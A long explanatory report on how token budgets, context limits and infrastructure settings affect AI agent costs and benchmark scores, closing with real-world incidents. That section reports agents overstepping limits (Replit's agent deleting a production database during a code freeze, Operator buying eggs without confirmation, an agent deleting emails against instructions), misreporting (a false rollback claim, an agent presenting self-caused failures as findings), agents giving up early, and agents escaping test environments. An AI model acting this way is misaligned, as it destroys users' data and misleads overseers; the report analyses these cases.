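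A loop uses more tokens late in a run because the agent rereads its whole history at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that makes 20 failed attempts at the start of a run reads 420,000 tokens. If it makes them after step 50, it reads 2.4 million, nearly as many as in the first 50 steps combined.

INTENT's formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which may be reasonable when a service is randomly busy but not when it is down. Suppose an airline's booking service is down all day on 5% of days and answers half of all calls on other days. The chance that it is down rises from 5% to 63% after five failures in a row, and to 98% after ten. If the service is down, an agent that still expects the next call to work half the time will keep paying for calls that can't succeed, unless it has a limit on identical retries.

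Agents can also waste a budget without repeating themselves. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how a new Anthropic model behaved in Devin, the company's coding agent. In one case, two programs were trying to use the same network port, and the model wrote a complicated custom script when it could have shut one of them down. At other times it used more tokens summarizing its work than doing it. These are a developer's observations, and Cognition doesn't report how often either problem occurred.

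### Training agents to keep to a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself, which trackers and planners leave unchanged. They used two small versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and ran most of their tests in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for music, payments and other tasks.

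The budget could limit steps, calls to apps or tokens. The token budget counted only what the model wrote, including its reasoning, and not the instructions or the apps' replies. After every step, the agent saw how many tokens it had left and how many the last step had used. It also had to predict how many the next step would use.

Seeing their balance wasn't enough to keep these small models within budget. Before the extra training, the 9-billion-parameter model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded success regardless of how many tokens the model used, helped somewhat, but the model still often went over budget.

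Lamb and colleagues then compared ten ways of including the budget in the reward, four of which show the main trade-offs. The percentage points show how far, on average, each method's share of tasks solved within the budget fell below that of the best method at each budget.

- Cut-off (7.6 points): the run stops at the limit, and the model gets 1 for succeeding before then.
- Gate (3.3 points): the run may continue past the limit, but the model gets 1 only for succeeding within it and 0 otherwise.
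- Gate with penalty (6.0 points): the same, except that the model gets −1 whenever it overspends.
- Dual (2.9 points): the model loses part of its reward for overspending, and loses more the further it goes over. The penalty also rises at budgets that the model often exceeds.

The cut-off probably did worse than the gate because it deleted everything after the limit, including useful examples. Under the gate, a model that runs past the limit gets no reward but can still learn from the whole run.

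Agents generally stayed within budget most often under the gate with a penalty, but they solved fewer tasks. The penalty encourages caution. Suppose an agent near its limit has a chance p of finishing within budget and will otherwise overspend. Under the plain gate, its expected score for continuing is p, which is never worse than the 0 it gets for stopping. Under the penalty, the expected score for continuing is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the agent does better to stop unless p is above one half.

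The trained agents adapted to their budgets. They made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had only ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. The improvements also carried over to budgets not seen in training, harder tasks, and a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

None of the methods kept agents within budget every time, so software is still needed to enforce a strict limit. Their ranking is also uncertain, because most comparisons used a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the training for one method, its success rate at medium budgets varied by about ten points between runs, more than the average gaps between the four methods above.

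A budget that counts only the tokens an agent writes also leaves out part of what the agent costs to run. If an agent writes 200 tokens at each of 50 steps, AppWorld counts 10,000 tokens against its budget. A company that resends the history at each step would also pay for the 2.6 million tokens the agent reads, some of them at the cached price. An agent trained to write less could cost more if it took more, shorter steps.

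### Finishing too early

Some agents stop early even though they have tokens left. In September 2025, Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated the remaining space, giving estimates that were very precise but wrong. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name need not imply that the model feels anything.

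Cognition's first remedy was to add reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt. It also had success with enabling a window of one million tokens but letting the agent use only 200,000, so the model never came close to the apparent limit.

Cognition also considered replacing Devin's memory system with the model's own notes. In these notes, the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin performed worse when it relied on them.

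An engineer at Anthropic reported the same early finishing in Sonnet 4.5. Compaction did not fix it, so the scaffold had to clear the context window and start a new agent with a written handover. The engineer dropped these resets for Claude Opus 4.5, where the behavior had largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how assumptions built into a scaffold go out of date as models improve.

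Cognition and Anthropic reached similar conclusions independently, but neither gave a rate or a controlled comparison. Developers still report agents ending tasks early. Anthropic's prompting guide for Fable 5.2 warns about this, though it links the problem to lower effort settings, not to a full context window.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested this behaviour in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 discs, which always fit within the models' token limits. Other language models checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. The table shows the share of each model's failures in which it gave up for this stated reason.

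| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

After adjusting for the model and the number of discs, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when a model expressed such worries. Correct answers were also 54% longer. Models that expressed the worry overestimated the token count of their answers by about 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%.

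These results don't prove that the worry caused the failures. A solution that is already going badly may make both complaints about length and failure more likely. The researchers also asked for the token estimates after the answer was finished, so a wrong estimate might result from a troubled attempt.

Their training experiment is a better test of whether these worries cause failure. They trained another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such worries. On five-disc puzzles, which it had not seen in training, the rate of expressed worry fell from 28% to 12%, but accuracy rose only from 76.7% to 83.3%, or about two more puzzles out of 30. On seven-disc puzzles, the rate of worry also fell by nearly half, but the model still failed more than 90% of the time. Much of the giving up therefore seems to have happened on puzzles this model couldn't solve anyway.

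Sonnet 4.5's low share doesn't necessarily contradict Cognition's findings, because the puzzle involved no tools or long working sessions. The method also counted only worries that the model stated, so it would miss an agent that took a shortcut without mentioning any worry.

In November 2026, Devoto and colleagues tested four models as tool-using agents on 90 questions about US government finances, which required reading many long documents. They set context limits ranging from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and gave each model a tool for compacting its own history. For comparison, they also ran the same models in a scaffold that compacted the history automatically.

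With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and gave an answer after its first warning that space was running out. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and carried on. Across all the limits, Opus 5.5 used the compaction tool in only 4% of tasks, and at small limits it scored lower than it did with automatic compaction. This isn't quite what Cognition described, because the space really was running out, but Opus 5.5 was wrong to finish when it could have compacted its history to make more room.

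Models can also compact too early. The researchers had told them to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted when the context was 29% full, and Opus 5.5 when it was 16% full. Without the instruction, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction at limits of 128,000 tokens and above. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs. Lamb and colleagues say that this penalty is of the same kind as the gate with a penalty, which made their own agents stay within budget but solve fewer tasks.

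A model that handles compaction well can perform much better when it controls the process itself. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of the questions correctly when it managed its own history, compared with 21% under automatic compaction. It shortened its prompts more aggressively than the other models, and after 19% of its compactions it retrieved removed material from the archive.

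## How does the budget allowed in a test change the result?

A benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget, but leaderboards often list it under the model's name alone.

Suppose the airline tests an agent on 100 flight changes, with a cap of 200,000 tokens on each. The agent completes 60 correctly, gets 10 wrong and reaches the cap partway through the other 30. Most tests would report a success rate of 60%, because they count an unfinished run as a failure. With a higher cap, the agent might complete any number of the other 30, so its success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

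After its runs finish, METR checks whether the model's token budget was large enough. One way to check this is to look at how the failed runs ended. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports this for runs in which agents were told whether each answer was right. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39% of the unsolved runs had used up their 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% of the unsolved runs had used up their 30 million, and nearly all the rest ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. With more tokens, agents might have solved some of the failed TerminalBench tasks but very few of the SWE-Bench Pro ones.

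The effect of the scaffold is less predictable. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 forum post, criticised METR for not testing models in the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds. A correction later added to the post said that METR had tried both and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds.

### How success grows with tokens

The AISI researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with much larger budgets than usual. Each agent could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the scaffold used compaction. The table shows how much the average score rose from the top of the usual budget range to the study's largest budget.

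| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose little, partly because testers already allow large budgets on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these software tasks by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

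The scoring was also generous, since a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. In half the runs, the software told the agent whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A programmer with good tests can give an agent such feedback, but someone asking a research question usually can't.

Longer tasks need more tokens. For 289 software and security tasks, AISI compared how long each takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and week-long work runs into billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine a strong model's time horizon. When AISI raised the cap on its security tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% time horizon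 rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is rough, because the longest task AISI had listed in that set a few months earlier was 12 hours.

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in these horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which means horizons doubled in about five-eighths of the time. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so tests with a small budget understate their ability more.

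However, each further gain in success takes more tokens than the last. In earlier work on security tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added four points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, would add about 17 points. The last four of those points would require doubling the budget from 25 million to 50 million tokens.

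### Where more spending stops helping

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

A plateau can depend on how the agent uses its tokens, though. Splitting the HealthBench budget among ten separate attempts instead of one long one raised the share of conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, although somebody would still have to recognise the good answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same split raised success only from 67% to 70%. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts of one million tokens each than with one attempt of ten million, so these models evidently need long attempts for hard mathematics.

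*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a more recent paper, tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Terra changed its average score by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). This is a weak test of a larger budget, because the higher setting used only 12% more tokens. Taking a majority vote over three runs tripled the compute but added just 0.5 points. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three would have added 4.5 points, so the runs contained better answers that the vote did not select.

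### Reporting accuracy and cost together

The case for cost-controlled evaluation, which measures an agent's cost as well as its accuracy, goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared elaborate programming agents with simple ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. One simple agent called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than it did, and a third cost over 50 times as much. If a test ignores cost, a developer can move up the leaderboard just by having the agent retry, and nobody can tell whether a more elaborate design improved the result.

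The same two researchers led a much larger project the following year. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. For each benchmark, the researchers plotted accuracy against cost and drew the frontier, which consists of the agents whose accuracy no other agent or mixture of agents could beat for the same money.

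The most expensive agent was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was on it in seven. A very cheap agent can be on the frontier while failing most of its tasks, so being there doesn't make a model a good choice for every job. Small gains in accuracy were often expensive. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 therefore cost about 4.5 times as much per completed task.

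The largest cost gap was on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. Running Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577, while running GPT-5 in another cost $171, and their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the model also changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

They also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about 18 of the 36 would fall on each side, so the result is weak evidence that more reasoning does harm. It is better evidence that the models of 2025 could not be relied on to turn extra reasoning into extra accuracy. The higher setting for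 Claude models was modest, at 4,096 tokens.

### The cost of a verified success

A buyer who can check results and retry cares about the price of a result that works. Suppose an attempt costs c, a perfect check costs v, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The buyer always pays for one attempt and one check. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, and the buyer is back at the start. The expected cost E is therefore:

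E = (c + v) + (1 − p) × E

Solving for E gives:

E = (c + v) / p

If an attempt costs $2, a check costs $1 and half of all attempts succeed, a verified success costs $6.

The price of checking each attempt can determine which agent is cheaper. Suppose a second agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. With a $1 check, it costs $6.67 per success, slightly more than the first agent. If a person has to do the checking for $5 per attempt, the cost per success rises to $14 for the first agent but only $11.11 for the second, because the second needs fewer checks per success.

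*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but leaves out the cost of checking. It reports that taking a majority vote, or having a model revise its own answer, rarely saved money. Under the formula, voting rarely pays off because a vote among three attempts triples the cost, so it must triple the success rate to break even. Voting can still be worthwhile when a wrong answer is expensive.

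Real checks also miss some failures. Suppose the check in the $6 example accepts every correct result but catches only 80% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, which cost $300 in total, the buyer accepts 50 correct results and 10 wrong ones, so each accepted result costs $5. The worse check makes the agent look cheaper, but one in six accepted results is wrong. If each wrong flight change costs the airline $100 to fix, the ten mistakes add $1,000, and the true cost is $26 per correct result.

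The formula also fails when repeated attempts at the same task tend to fail together. Suppose an agent like the airline's steady one always completes half of the flight changes and never the other half, and the airline allows five attempts at each. A change the agent can do costs $3, and one it can't do costs $15. The airline therefore pays $18 per success, three times the $6 that the formula gives for an average success rate of 50%. If the airline allowed only one attempt at each change, it would get the same successes for $6 each.

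Erol and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating the cost separately for each problem. If a model never solves a problem, its cost for that problem is infinite, and a human expert is the cheapest option. An airline can't know in advance which changes its agent will never complete, but it can limit retries and pass the remaining cases to its staff.

### Memory, machines and time

A test's designer decides how much memory and time an agent gets to run the software it writes. These limits are also a budget, though few leaderboards list them.

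Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the company varied the memory and processing power available to an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of each for every task. It ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit. Success was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

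Under strict enforcement, the system shut down a task's workspace if it exceeded its allowance even for a moment, and 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the runs that avoided these errors would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, as the agent could now try things that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On one statistical task, some models ran out of memory installing a full set of data-science tools before they had written any code, while others wrote the necessary mathematics from scratch. Both approaches can work under a loose limit, but a tight one favours the second.

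The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Small leads can also arise by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked.

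*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, found that removing the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed scores by 5 to 10 points. The paper did not measure the separate effects of servers and bandwidth, but it explains that an agent has less time for the problem if the model's server is slow, or if several tasks on one machine share a connection while they download software. Fortune's June 2026 article on the research, *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), said more broadly that server reliability, network bandwidth and timeout settings could move scores by 5 to 10 points. It also described "benchmaxing", the practice of raising scores through better server configurations.

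| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

The 13 models tested both with and without time limits scored an average of 5.6 points higher without them. Most of the gain came from a handful of the 89 tasks, and the researchers name five that repeatedly timed out under the limits but were reliably solvable without them. Five of 89 tasks are worth 5.6 points, so a few slow tasks could account for the whole average gain. Removing the limits also put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.3, but the margins of error, about four points either way, are too wide to be sure of the order.

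These results don't show that companies inflate their scores. Gupta and colleagues matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 comparisons, which would be surprising if developers had generally relied on special server settings. Published scores can still be hard to compare, because most developers report Terminal-Bench results with the limits on, while the scores for Alibaba's Qwen models come from runs without them.

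### Equal cost or each model's best?

Researchers disagree about whether to compare models at equal cost or to give each one the budget it needs to perform its best. The HumanEval results strongly support comparing at equal cost, because otherwise a higher score may reflect only more retries. Equal-cost comparisons are also more useful to businesses, which have to pay for the agents they choose.

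Comparing agents at equal dollar cost can give a different result from comparing them at equal token use. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars. In a 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues recommended that buyers compare agents by dollar cost. For scientific comparisons, they preferred measures such as computing power because prices change, as when the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.

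Supporters of testing at full strength reply that a test giving every model the same small budget measures the budget as much as the model. They see this as most important in safety tests, since a well-funded attacker won't stop at a tester's cap. But it is hard to decide when a model has reached its best, and if success keeps rising with every doubling of tokens, there may be no natural place to stop. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, proposes letting an AI spend until its performance levels off or, for those who care about cost, until it has spent more than a person would charge for the same task. If a clerk's work on a flight change costs the airline $5, an agent could spend up to $5 on it.

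In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed plotting performance against computing power instead of reporting a single score, and AISI recommends much the same. METR (2026) considers a score at one fixed budget good enough for most purposes if performance reliably levels off early as the budget grows, but less useful if performance keeps rising.

A curve of score against budget is most informative when the better choice depends on the budget or the task. On one group of tasks in *InfoOrgBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came within 3.2 points of GPT-6.1 Sol while using about a fifth of the tokens. On another group, Sol scored 27.1 points higher than Sonnet but used about four times as many tokens. A buyer might reasonably choose Sonnet for the first group of tasks and Sol for the second.

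Curves are expensive to produce because they require long runs. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web after estimating that running it would cost about $20,000. AISI saves some money by using its long runs to work out the results for smaller budgets. An agent that first gets the right answer after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million. But an agent told it has only 2 million tokens may work differently from the start, as the web-search agents did when they were shown how many calls they had left. The low end of such a curve may therefore underestimate what an agent can do on a small budget.

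## How do agents fail in real use, and how often?

In tests, researchers choose an agent's task, set its budget and decide when the run ends. Agents working in real databases or inboxes run without those controls, and their mistakes can destroy data. Published incidents show in some detail how such mistakes happen. The best evidence on how often they happen comes from organisations that have measured agents on their own work.

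### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database holding real data that belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was using the agent, which builds software from plain-language requests, in what NDTV called a 12-day coding experiment. SFist (2025) reported that he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

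The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

Press reports quoted the agent's explanation at length. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to score the damage, rated it 95 out of 100. This explanation is poor evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to a user who was demanding one, and had just been wrong about the rollback.

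Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and that this "should never be possible". The freeze seems to have been only an instruction that the software didn't enforce. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started building a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

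The blogger Jack Vanlightly came across another case a few days later, in which Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI said in its announcement, which Futurism quoted, that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order.

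Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, gave an AI agent his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." The agent needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search. It bought the eggs without asking him, and the order came to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

The request was slightly underspecified. "Find" doesn't mean "buy", but the delivery address made a purchase look more plausible. OpenAI had a confirmation step for such cases, and the agent skipped it. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. In a statement printed by the NZ Herald, the company also said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was presumably not the only missed confirmation. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and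 better detection of ambiguous requests. ChatGPT's later agent mode also asks for permission before it buys something or sends an email, according to AARP.

### The inbox and the missing instruction

OpenClaw is free software that runs an agent on the user's computer and can connect it to email and other accounts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox, although she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

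Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for some time without trouble. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the resulting summary left out her instruction to wait. This fits what is known about how agents lose instructions, but it is her own interpretation. A model can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context, as Replit's agent seems to have done.

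OpenClaw is an open-source project, so there was no seller to give a refund. Yue said she had made a rookie mistake, which seems a little harsh. Most people would try an agent on their big inbox after it had worked well on a small one for weeks, but the small inbox could never have triggered this failure.

In all three cases, the user or the developer relied on the agent to stop and ask. A permission that the software enforces would have been safer. If an email agent can't use the delete function until its owner presses a button, it can't delete messages just because a summary left out her instruction.

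### Project Vend

An agent can also fail without doing anything dramatic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent's job was to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging service, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

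The shop lost money, mostly through ordinary bad decisions:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15. The agent said it would keep the request in mind.
- When one employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. These purchases caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
- It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, it announced an end to the staff discount, then brought it back within days.
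- For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Around 1 April, the agent also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests, and thought that better tools and clearer instructions would prevent many of the errors. In a second phase, described that December, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent proper records of stock and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks with a loss became rare. It is hard to say which change helped most, since the model, tools and procedures all changed, but Anthropic gave the procedures a good deal of credit.

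Project Vend also doesn't fully represent ordinary use. Some of the staff tried to make the agent misbehave for fun, and few real shops have customers like that.

### The experiment that ran out of tokens

These agents are now old. A case from October 2026 involves a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and no attacker. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had been trying out agents on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what happened when Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models.

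The agent chose the token budget for the models it was evaluating and set it too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though its own setup had caused them. This made the models look weaker than they were.

Since this was a trial, nobody acted on the finding and the only damage was a failed task. But the mistake is more worrying than the egg purchase in one way, which is that it's harder to notice. Fowler noticed his purchase when the eggs were delivered. A researcher given a well-written report with a plausible conclusion would have had to check how the individual runs ended to find the error.

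### What can a single case prove?

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen. It can also show how the failure happened if somebody kept the instruction and the record of actions. Single incidents are especially useful for refuting claims that a safeguard always works. For example, Operator once ordered groceries without approval, which shows that it does not always ask first.

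It can't give a rate. The number of incidents that reach the public is roughly:

reports = runs × failure rate × chance that a failure gets reported

Suppose ten people report that an agent deleted their files. If the agent has made a million runs and users report one failure in ten, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If it has made 100 million runs and users report every failure, the rate is 1 in 10 million. The ten reports fit both rates equally well, and outsiders usually know neither the number of runs nor what share of failures users report.

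Successful runs go unreported because an agent tidying an inbox correctly isn't news. Fowler's column, for example, also praised Operator for keeping him from falling for a pricing trick by Comcast, his internet provider, but the incident database has an entry only for the eggs. Failures that nobody notices go unreported too. Many people have probably paid slightly too much for something an agent chose and never found out.

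Larger counts have the same problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. Eighty is a lot for something that should never happen, and the count may be all that matters legally, but estimating reliability also requires the number of runs. Nor does a rising count show whether agents are getting worse. If people use agents ten times as much and the failure rate halves, incidents still increase fivefold.

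The companies that run the agents do have these numbers, and a few have begun to publish some of them.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without human help. The results depend on how long the task would take a person:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
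|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents working on their own still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, though their success rate had doubled since March.

Agents' success rates vary widely by kind of work. According to EconoTimes, between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run a finished model for its users (inference and serving).

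OpenAI had explained its general method in a September report with the same main title. An AI classifier reads the record of each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The September figures left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 37 out of 100 tasks succeeded, 43 failed and 20 were unclear, the published success rate would be 37/80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

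OpenAI's main caution is that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which can raise the average success rate even if the agents don't improve. For example, an agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks has a 25% success rate if it does only serving work. If monitoring grows to 39% of its tasks, its success rate rises to 46%, an increase about as large as the reported gain.

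A shift that extreme is unlikely, and the mix can also shift toward harder tasks. OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time. If tasks also became harder within each time band, the figures would understate how much the agents improved. The only good way to separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks would be to give old and new agents the same tasks.

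In the same report, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that can't finish alone may therefore still finish after a correction or two, and the unassisted success rate excludes these cases.

Researchers at OpenAI use agents heavily despite the failures. In October the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. In mid-August the figures were just over $600 and $7,000. These amounts are calculated at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and its own costs may be quite different. OpenAI also warns that the increase partly reflects more expensive models and changes in how the agents and their scaffolds behave, so it doesn't only measure how much more work researchers hand over.

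### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

OpenAI measured its own product on tasks its staff had chosen to delegate. Epoch picked tasks its staff regularly do and held the agents to the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. None met that standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

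In the October round, which used earlier models, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

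Epoch then graded the output against a rubric of criteria that an employee's work would also have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it.

Some criteria are also much easier than others. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In graphic design, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The models did best at coding and data analysis, though open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with those.

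Epoch's result comes from only 11 tasks, so it doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 24%. An agent with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of failing 11 independent tasks in a row. The choice of tasks also lowers the result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that agents can already do leaves room to measure improvement, which a benchmark needs, but it also means the result doesn't show that agents can do none of Epoch's work.

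Agents also improved a lot over the year. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate some of his own tasks with agents, and they failed at all of them. By October, Epoch had partly handed over at least one of those tasks to agents.

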